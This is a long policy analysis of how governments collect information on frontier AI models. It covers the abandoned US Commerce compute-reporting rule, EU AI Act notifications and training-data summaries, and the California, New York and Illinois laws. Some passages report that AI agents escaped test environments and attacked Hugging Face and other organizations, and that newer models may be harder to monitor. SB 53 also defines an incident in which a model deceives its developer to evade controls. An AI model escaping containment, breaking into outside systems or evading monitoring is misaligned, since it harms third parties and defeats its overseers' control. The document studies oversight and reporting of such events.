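Companies also had to consider how BIS, which runs US export controls, might use their answers. Egan and colleagues warned that the reports could inform future restrictions on foreign access to AI models, so a company might have been less candid about a model's dangerous abilities. Sharing the reports more widely would probably have made this worse. IAPS's summary of its recommendations does not address the effect on candor.

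Commenters disagreed about using computing thresholds to decide who must report. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, objected to them. The Future of Life Institute accepted them but questioned the number for clusters. It pointed out that a cluster at the threshold could train a 10^26-operation model in 11 days, and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate. A cluster of that size could do the same training in about four months at its theoretical maximum, so under the proposed rule its owner could host a reportable training run without having to report the cluster. The Future of Life Institute also proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips.

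CCIA wanted consistent guidance on measuring compute, based on best practices such as those of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also thought the definition of a training run was unclear, and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count as one. A clear list would also have helped the agency by making companies' reports comparable.

### How the rule ended

Egan and colleagues had expected BIS to move quickly, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, a little over three months after the comment period ended. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*, the revocation fulfilled a campaign pledge, and the 2024 Republican platform had called the order "dangerous".

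Three days later, the Trump administration issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It told senior White House officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expected officials to examine the reporting rule closely and perhaps block it.

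BIS's power to survey companies did not come from the 2023 order, so revoking the order did not make the rule legally impossible. But the revocation removed the instruction to use that power for this purpose, and BIS would have had to rewrite the proposal, which cited the order throughout.

BIS does not appear to have said why it went no further with the rule. The most likely reasons are that the rule came from an order Trump had promised to abolish and that it imposed a new duty on companies he wanted to free from regulation. BIS could still have defended the rule under the new policy. It had justified the reports mainly by the needs of the defense industry and the competitiveness of American companies, and Trump's own order named economic competitiveness and national security among its goals. An administration that wanted to lead the world in AI might also have found it useful to know how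 many American companies were planning very large training runs.

BIS also does not appear to have published a withdrawal notice in the Federal Register. The rule's record in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules that agencies are working on, is confusing. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) shows it as a new entry at the "Prerule Stage" in July 2024. More than a year later, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that BIS had moved the rule to the "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 edition, although Trump had revoked the order behind it more than seven months before.

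This probably does not mean that BIS intended to finish the reporting rule, since agencies can leave inactive entries on the list. In the same edition, BIS listed a separate action to rescind the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips. BIS had already issued that rule and needed a formal step to remove it, but it could abandon the reporting rule without one because the reporting rule had never taken effect.

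*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists pending, completed and withdrawn rules from the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which covers planned work from November 2025 through October 2026. The reporting rule is not among them, but the firm selected rules that affect international trade and may have left out a domestic reporting requirement for that reason. The full agenda lists each rule by identification number, and the number for this rule is RIN 0694-AJ55.

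To revive the rule, BIS would probably have to publish a new proposal and ask for comments again, because the 2024 version depends on a revoked order and on thresholds that BIS chose when almost no model exceeded them.

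## What must developers tell the European Commission, and what has it received?

The EU AI Act is the main law that still requires developers to tell a government when a model passes a compute threshold, now that the 2023 order has been revoked and the Commerce proposal abandoned. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even one with no office there, so the European Commission could collect figures from American and Chinese developers. The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025.

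### When a developer must notify

The Act has two tiers of duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the basic tier covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, or images or video from text. The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so a developer can usually tell from training compute whether its model qualifies, before testing it.

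*Article 52* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, gives developers at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission long before the model exists. *Recital 112* of the Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. According to the law firm Steptoe, developers should therefore estimate the total computation before they start a large training run, and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

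A developer that approved a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on March 2 and expected it to finish in September would have to notify the Commission by March 16. The Commerce proposal called for quarterly filings, but Article 52 requires one notice per model and no follow-up if the developer cancels or shrinks the run. A yearly count of notices would therefore include unfinished models unless the Commission's staff went back and checked.

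The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a developer relying on the compute presumption, this probably means an estimate of the operations used in training. But Article 52 does not expressly ask for the total, so a company might try to show only that it had passed 10^25.

When it notifies the Commission, a developer can also argue that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can add models itself if it learns of one that a developer failed to report or if a model meets the criteria in an annex to the Act. After six months, the developer of a model added under those criteria can ask for a new assessment if it has new reasons.

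These procedures mean that the number of systemic-risk models will differ from the number of models above 10^25 operations. Successful challenges lower the number of systemic-risk models, and the Commission's own designations raise it. Modified models also complicate the count. Steptoe explains that a company that modifies another company's model may become responsible for the new version, and that the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and another company used 5 × 10^24 to modify it, the second company would also have to notify the Commission, although it used only half the threshold.

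### The list the Commission has to publish

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list. The Commission's web page for Article 52, which reproduces the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, links to the guidelines for developers but not to any list.

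The Commission has also moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its agenda for the year, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). That delay affects only models that the Commission would designate itself, so it is a poor reason for not listing models that developers have notified to the Commission.

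The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, probably has a working version of the list. When it sent questions to developers in August 2026, it sent extra ones to those with systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The AI Office could hardly have done this without some record of which companies had such models.

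Even a list containing only model names would be useful. Most of the models would already be on sale, so their names would reveal little, and researchers could match them to release dates and count how many were added each year. They could also see which models the Commission thought were above the threshold when outside evidence was insufficient to tell. Listing an unreleased model would reveal to competitors that a company was training something large, but the trade-secret exception would probably let the Commission leave such models out until release.

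### Compute, training time and energy

The most useful numbers are in the technical documentation, which Article 53 requires developers to write and keep current. Annex XI, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. None of the American laws and proposals expressly requires all three.

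But developers only have to provide this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request", according to the European Commission's questions and answers on these models. Until the AI Office asks, a developer could have an exact operation count on file that no official has seen.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a developer that does not know a model's energy use can base the figure on the computing resources. An energy figure calculated this way adds no independent information. For example, two developers might each use 3 × 10^25 operations. If one assumes that its machines perform 4 × 10^11 operations per joule of electricity, it would report about 21 gigawatt-hours. If the other assumes twice as many, it would report about 10. The twofold difference would come entirely from the assumptions. A common method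 would fix this, but according to Bertuzzi, the Commission has put that off too.

Companies can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for technical documentation, which makes figures from different developers easier to compare. Its safety chapter commits companies with systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before release. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. X and Meta still have to write technical documentation, but they have not committed to using the standard form.

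Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential, and Article 53 applies that rule to the technical documentation. The Commission could probably publish totals that did not reveal any one company's figures, but this would be as difficult as it was for BIS because there are so few frontier developers.

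| Information | How the Commission gets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk condition | Unasked, within two weeks | The Commission; the public should see the model on the list |
| Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | Unasked, without undue delay | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Safety framework and model reports | Unasked, from companies that signed the Code's safety chapter | The AI Office |
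| Training compute, training time and energy use | On request | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Summary of training content | The developer publishes it | Everyone |

### The first year of notifications

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone or compel an answer. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers still had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and most of the relevant companies signed the Code. The AI Office "has therefore received information" and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks.

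The Commission does not give the number of notices, models or companies, or say how much of the information came from Article 52 notices and how much from the dialogues. It calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expected to hold more of them after August 2026. They may be a good way to improve a company's safety testing, but they are much less useful for measuring trends, since the AI Office can ask each company different questions at different times.

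Any count of notices would also be incomplete at first. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. All three models on Epoch AI's list above 10^26 operations came out before August 2, 2025. If their developers had already offered them in Europe by then, the Commission may not receive formal notice of them until 2027. Notices for older models could then arrive together and make 2027 look like a year of sudden growth. The Commission could correct for this by sorting the models by release date, but outsiders counting notices could not.

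### Summaries of training data

Of the documents these rules require, only the summary of training content is meant to be public. It covers all stages of training and follows a template from the AI Office. Steptoe describes three parts: general information, including the size and type of the data; the main data sources, including the most heavily used websites; and how the developer handled copyright and illegal content.

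The summary contains no compute figure and is mainly meant to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. Outsiders can still use the summaries to test the Act, because anyone can look for them and read them.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 public summaries by August 7, 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) evaluated 38 of them against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Most earned a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The researchers also listed 20 models that they thought should have had a summary but did not, excluding older models with the 2027 deadline.

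The low grades came mostly from vague or missing details. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The archive changes with every update, so readers cannot tell which pages went into the model. Developers are also supposed to list the websites they crawled themselves, but none named specific sites. Some, including Mistral, left out the identifiers of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. AIAL also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether the company used it on a particular model.

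The 39 published and 20 missing summaries do not reliably show what share of the required summaries developers have published. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, so the 39 summaries do not correspond to 39 models. The number missing also depends on AIAL's judgment. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that OpenAI might not owe a second one if Sol was built on Luna and does not differ from it significantly, but plans to treat such models separately in future.

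Some of the missing summaries may also exist but be hard to find. AIAL found several only after a long manual search, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Making a summary hard to find is itself a failing, since Steptoe says it should be clearly visible on the developer's website.

The gap among Chinese developers is too large to explain in this way. AIAL found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. It also found none from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 reportedly compares well with the larger American models. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models, but according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's exemptions for open models do not cover the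 training summary. If Chinese developers are equally reluctant to notify the Commission about their largest models, its records will be weakest on the companies that European officials probably know least about.

AIAL also reported that many more developers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. The increase is good for compliance, but the number of summaries may not reliably measure growth, because companies may publish more of them simply out of fear of fines.

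### The first formal requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The EU added 38 people to the office for this work, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

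The office used the first of these powers within the month. Mätzler dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives Saturday, August 29, perhaps because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

There is also some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests "legally binding", but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under other parts of the Act, a company can ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. But Article 91 gives the Commission a separate power to request information about general-purpose models, and WSGR Data Advisor warns that failing to comply with such a request can lead to a fine. So the title probably did not make the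 requests optional. The question seems to have had little practical effect, because Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered.

One group of questions covered model safety and security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and missing training summaries. Mondaq reports that the second group went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. However, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) suggests that the Commission used the same figure for all the recipients. The Commission did not name the recipients or say where they were based, although Arab 48 reported that some were Chinese.

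If Mondaq is right, the AI Office knew of more than 30 companies without a summary in the same month that AIAL listed only 20 missing models. That would mean the AI Office had a longer list of developers than the researchers did. Without a public register of the companies the Act covers, outsiders cannot work out what share comply.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, training time or energy. The AI Office may have asked for those figures in its dialogues or received estimates in notices, but nothing public shows that it has collected them from every developer. It could do so without a new law. Sending the same Article 91 request each year to every company with a systemic-risk model would give it the series of operation counts that BIS never had.

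### Why incident reports did not add up to a count

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. Financial Express reported that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them before the news became public.

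Even so, the Commission did not know how many such incidents there had been. On November 6 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies, and not only these two, sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

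That makes incident reports a weak measure of trends, since a company that improved its monitoring could report more incidents even if its agents behaved no worse. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, companies could report fewer incidents while more took place.

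In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make sure the EU can verify developers' claims about compute use and test results. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The existing powers allow both checks. Officials with access to a model can repeat a safety test, but to verify how many operations went into training it, they would need the developer's records or interviews with its engineers. Employees can also report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel, similar to the one that commenters had wanted BIS to set up.

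The AI Office has started to brief other officials on trends. On November 16 it presented a "stocktaking" of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board of EU member states discussed a similar stocktaking. The Commission has not said whether the material came from developers' confidential filings or from published research.

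## What do California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish or file?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on documents that developers write about themselves, some for the public and some for the Office of Emergency Services (OES). The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but unlike the EU's AI Office, state officials have no power under it to ask a developer how many operations it used. New York and Illinois have borrowed most of SB 53's structure.

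### What the public sees in California

The longest document is the "frontier AI framework", in which a company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to publish one. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

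The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. A framework need not cover smaller, more common harms, such as fraud against individuals.

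The law does not set a quality standard for the framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company could publish a weak framework and still comply, as long as the framework covers the ten subjects and the company follows it.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose. The most informative frameworks carry the most legal risk, because the state can check a promise to run a particular biology test before every release, while a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break.

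The other public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish for new models and substantially modified versions of old ones. Most of its basic fields, such as the release date and supported languages, would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize the results of their risk assessments, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe any other steps they took under the framework. Of the required items, only the results bear directly on capabilities, and the law does not specify which tests to run, what scale to use or how much detail to give.

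Developers also have some control over when they owe a report. Releasing a model to a few selected customers counts as deployment, but giving it to outside testers for evaluation does not. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. If two companies each update a model every month, one might publish twelve reports in a year and the other only two.

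Companies may redact both kinds of document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years but do not have to send it to OES, so officials may never see a redacted passage unless the state investigates.

### What only OES sees

SB 53 requires only one regular filing, a summary that large developers send to OES about the risks from internal use of their models. These summaries cover models the public may not know about. They are due every three months by default, but a company can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells OES in writing. One company could file four times a year and another once, and OES would have to account for the difference before comparing their filings.

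Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents", of which the law recognizes four:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

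The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The OES incident form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to cover which model was involved or where the incident took place, both of which the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in November.

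Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES does not have to review those reports. Employees who work on these risks can report to the attorney general, among others, and are legally protected from retaliation.

California exempts all of these filings from its public-records law. OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. It may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general will do the same for employee reports.

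Incident counts could also fall even if incidents continued at the same rate. OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. The federal document does not have to require reports to California, so OES could stop receiving a company's incident reports.

### No field asks for compute

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer from the Commerce example, is a large frontier developer under SB 53. It starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in January, uses the finished model internally from June and releases it in October.

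Starting the run would make Fernhill a frontier developer, if it was not one already, because the definition includes companies that intend to use more than 10^26 operations. But it has no duty to notify anyone. If it assesses the risks of internal use in June, it sends OES a summary. It publishes a transparency report in October. Fernhill does not have to give the number of operations, the training dates or the size of the cluster in either document, so it could have produced the same documents if the run had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

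A transparency report does not prove that a model passed the threshold, because a system card can serve as the report and developers can also publish system cards for smaller models.

Lawmakers could have asked for a compute figure in a confidential filing to OES, which already has a system for receiving sensitive reports. If the law had required the figure in the public report, many companies would probably have redacted it as a trade secret. Without the figure, officials have no routine way to learn which models the law covers, which makes it harder for the state to enforce.

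Outsiders can't easily verify an operation count that appears in no report, and California's legislature seems to have noticed this problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Among other things, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a definition applies.

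The closest thing to a compute requirement is a November 2026 recommendation from a panel of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The panel recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would show how far companies were handing their research over to AI, but not how much compute they used to train any model. The legislature has not yet acted on the proposal.

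One part of SB 53 does concern existing computing capacity. It calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, including an analysis of the state's current public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. In November the panel was still looking for a source of money and suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors.

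### New York's registry and its new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final amendments brought the act close to California's law, with identical frameworks and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

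New York's amendments added registration requirements, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Developers will also help pay for oversight and must report incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). To charge developers, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will need to know who they are, so New York should have a list of the companies its law covers, which California lacks.

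The law applies to frontier models developed or operated in New York. It exempts academic research, whereas the abandoned Commerce proposal would have covered universities. The final version also dropped the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

The office matters more for trend data than any of the current reporting fields. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rulemaking power as broad, so it could probably ask every registered developer for training compute without a new law. There is no sign that it plans to do so, and such rules would probably draw the same complaints about burden and secrecy that BIS received.

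New York can also accept federal laws or guidance in place of its own incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a federal reporting system is created, both states could receive less data from developers.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its main addition is that an independent third party must audit each large developer every year, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The act also protects whistleblowers, and these protections take effect a year before the audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

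An auditor could find things that a company's documents don't show, such as a test that the company promised in its framework but never ran. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the act as setting rules on auditors' access, how long to keep the results and how to publish them, so outsiders should also learn some of what the auditors find. With little extra work, Illinois could extend the audits to confirm each model's operation count, since the auditors will already have access to the company's records.

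Large developers choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead. Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, but they apply long-established accounting standards. AI auditors have few such standards so far, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same framework.

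| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes, same contents | Yes |
| Internal-use risk summaries | To OES, every three months or on the company's own schedule | To the new office | To the state |
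| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Official list of developers | No | Registration | Names of large developers that file a disclosure statement |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| First combined incident report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| Training compute or cluster size | Not required | Not required | Not required |

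The 72-hour limit for Illinois comes from *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), which describes the bill as the legislature passed it.

A developer will probably write one framework and one transparency report for all three states, so three laws will not produce three times as much information. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Congress could still override the state laws.

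Incident totals will be harder to combine, because a serious incident might be reportable in all three states. Once each state has anonymized its figures, a reader adding them up could count the same incident three times.

### What California has received so far

After eleven months, outsiders can inspect only what SB 53 requires developers to publish. Neither OES nor the Department of Technology appears to have published a list of the companies that have complied, and the law does not require one. Outsiders can look for frameworks on company websites, but if one is missing, they would need to know the company's revenue and the training compute of its models to tell whether it had broken the law.

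The existing frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as the legislatures of California and New York both found. The law added a duty to keep publishing the frameworks and to follow them. The better test will be whether a company under commercial pressure publishes a weaker framework, since it would now have to justify the change within 30 days.

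There is no public count of incident reports either. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It did not say how many of them developers had reported to OES, and under SB 53 they could have reported none.

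July's attack on Hugging Face shows why. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires no harm, but OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents had deceived the company itself and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents had escaped a test environment, but a lawyer could argue that they had broken through a technical barrier without deceiving anyone.

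CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that the law covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. This omits the fourth kind of incident, but the article is right that the bar for reporting is high. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI had asked for something similar in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

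The European rules worked better in this case, since OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, though it warns that the European duty also has important limits. It adds that the EU AI Act allows European regulators to share this information with their American counterparts. American officials could then learn from European regulators about an incident at a San Francisco company.

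Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and none appears to have been imposed. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the week of November 18 over cyberattacks by its agents, but it is unclear whether he relied on SB 53 or other laws. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published no transparency report would owe nothing under it.

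In September Newsom signed laws to certify independent organizations that can assess AI models and to set standards for auditors, according to Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The panel's November report, prepared in consultation with OES, proposed that California also set safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and cut the 15-day reporting window to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

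### A sound start, or a record of intentions?

Supporters think a disclosure law suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, takes this view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, similarly argues that the law leaves companies room to experiment while giving the state data on new risks.

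*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer, gives the fullest defense. It argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose what they do and government check their claims, which would produce evidence for later laws. One of the writers has since joined OES and another has joined Anthropic, which is a reason not to treat the report as disinterested.

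Their argument depends on the checking, and SB 53 provides for very little of it. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also leaves basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

Critics say SB 53 mostly records what companies intend to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Those rules would have given the public some recourse against a company that accurately described poor precautions. New York has since amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The group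 also complained that SB 53 is hard to update. For example, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model, but the legislature has to adopt it.

The critics are right about the frameworks, which are plans. Their criticism applies less to transparency reports, which must include assessment results, and to incident reports, which cover past events. However, companies choose the tests, and the legal definition of an incident excludes most of what has gone wrong so far. Illinois will add evidence about whether companies did what they promised, but not before 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reporting to verification.

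## What does Washington learn now, and what would the pending bills add?

Since Trump revoked the 2023 order, federal officials have learned about frontier models mainly through voluntary arrangements with companies. Under these, the government can examine models shortly before release but learns little about planned training runs or computing clusters. Members of Congress have proposed several mandatory schemes, but none had become law by early December 2026.

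### What companies share voluntarily

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced its current round of agreements in May 2026 and tests models from five large developers before release. Its results could make better trend data than the red-team results companies had to report under the 2023 order, because one group of testers can run the same tests on every company's models. But CAISI would have to keep some tests unchanged for years, and testers tend to replace a test once models do very well on it. Testing a finished model also does not reveal how many operations went into training it or which cluster was used.

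President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a scheme for models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, explains that the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order envisages a first release to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together.

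On this account, access comes after the designation, so it is unclear how the agency would score an unreleased model unless the developer had already let officials test it.

The benchmark could become the government's most consistent measure of one capability if officials run it on every important model and keep the tasks the same. Outsiders would not see the results. Participation may also be uneven. Levi and colleagues note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Companies that sell to the government therefore have more reason to take part than those that don't.

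The order does not appear to cover compute, clusters or plans. Officials might get 30 days' notice of a release, after training has finished. Under the abandoned Commerce rule, they would have heard about most large runs before training began.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and because the companies supervise themselves, officials will gain data from it only if the companies share what their auditors find.

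### What the FRONTIER Act would collect

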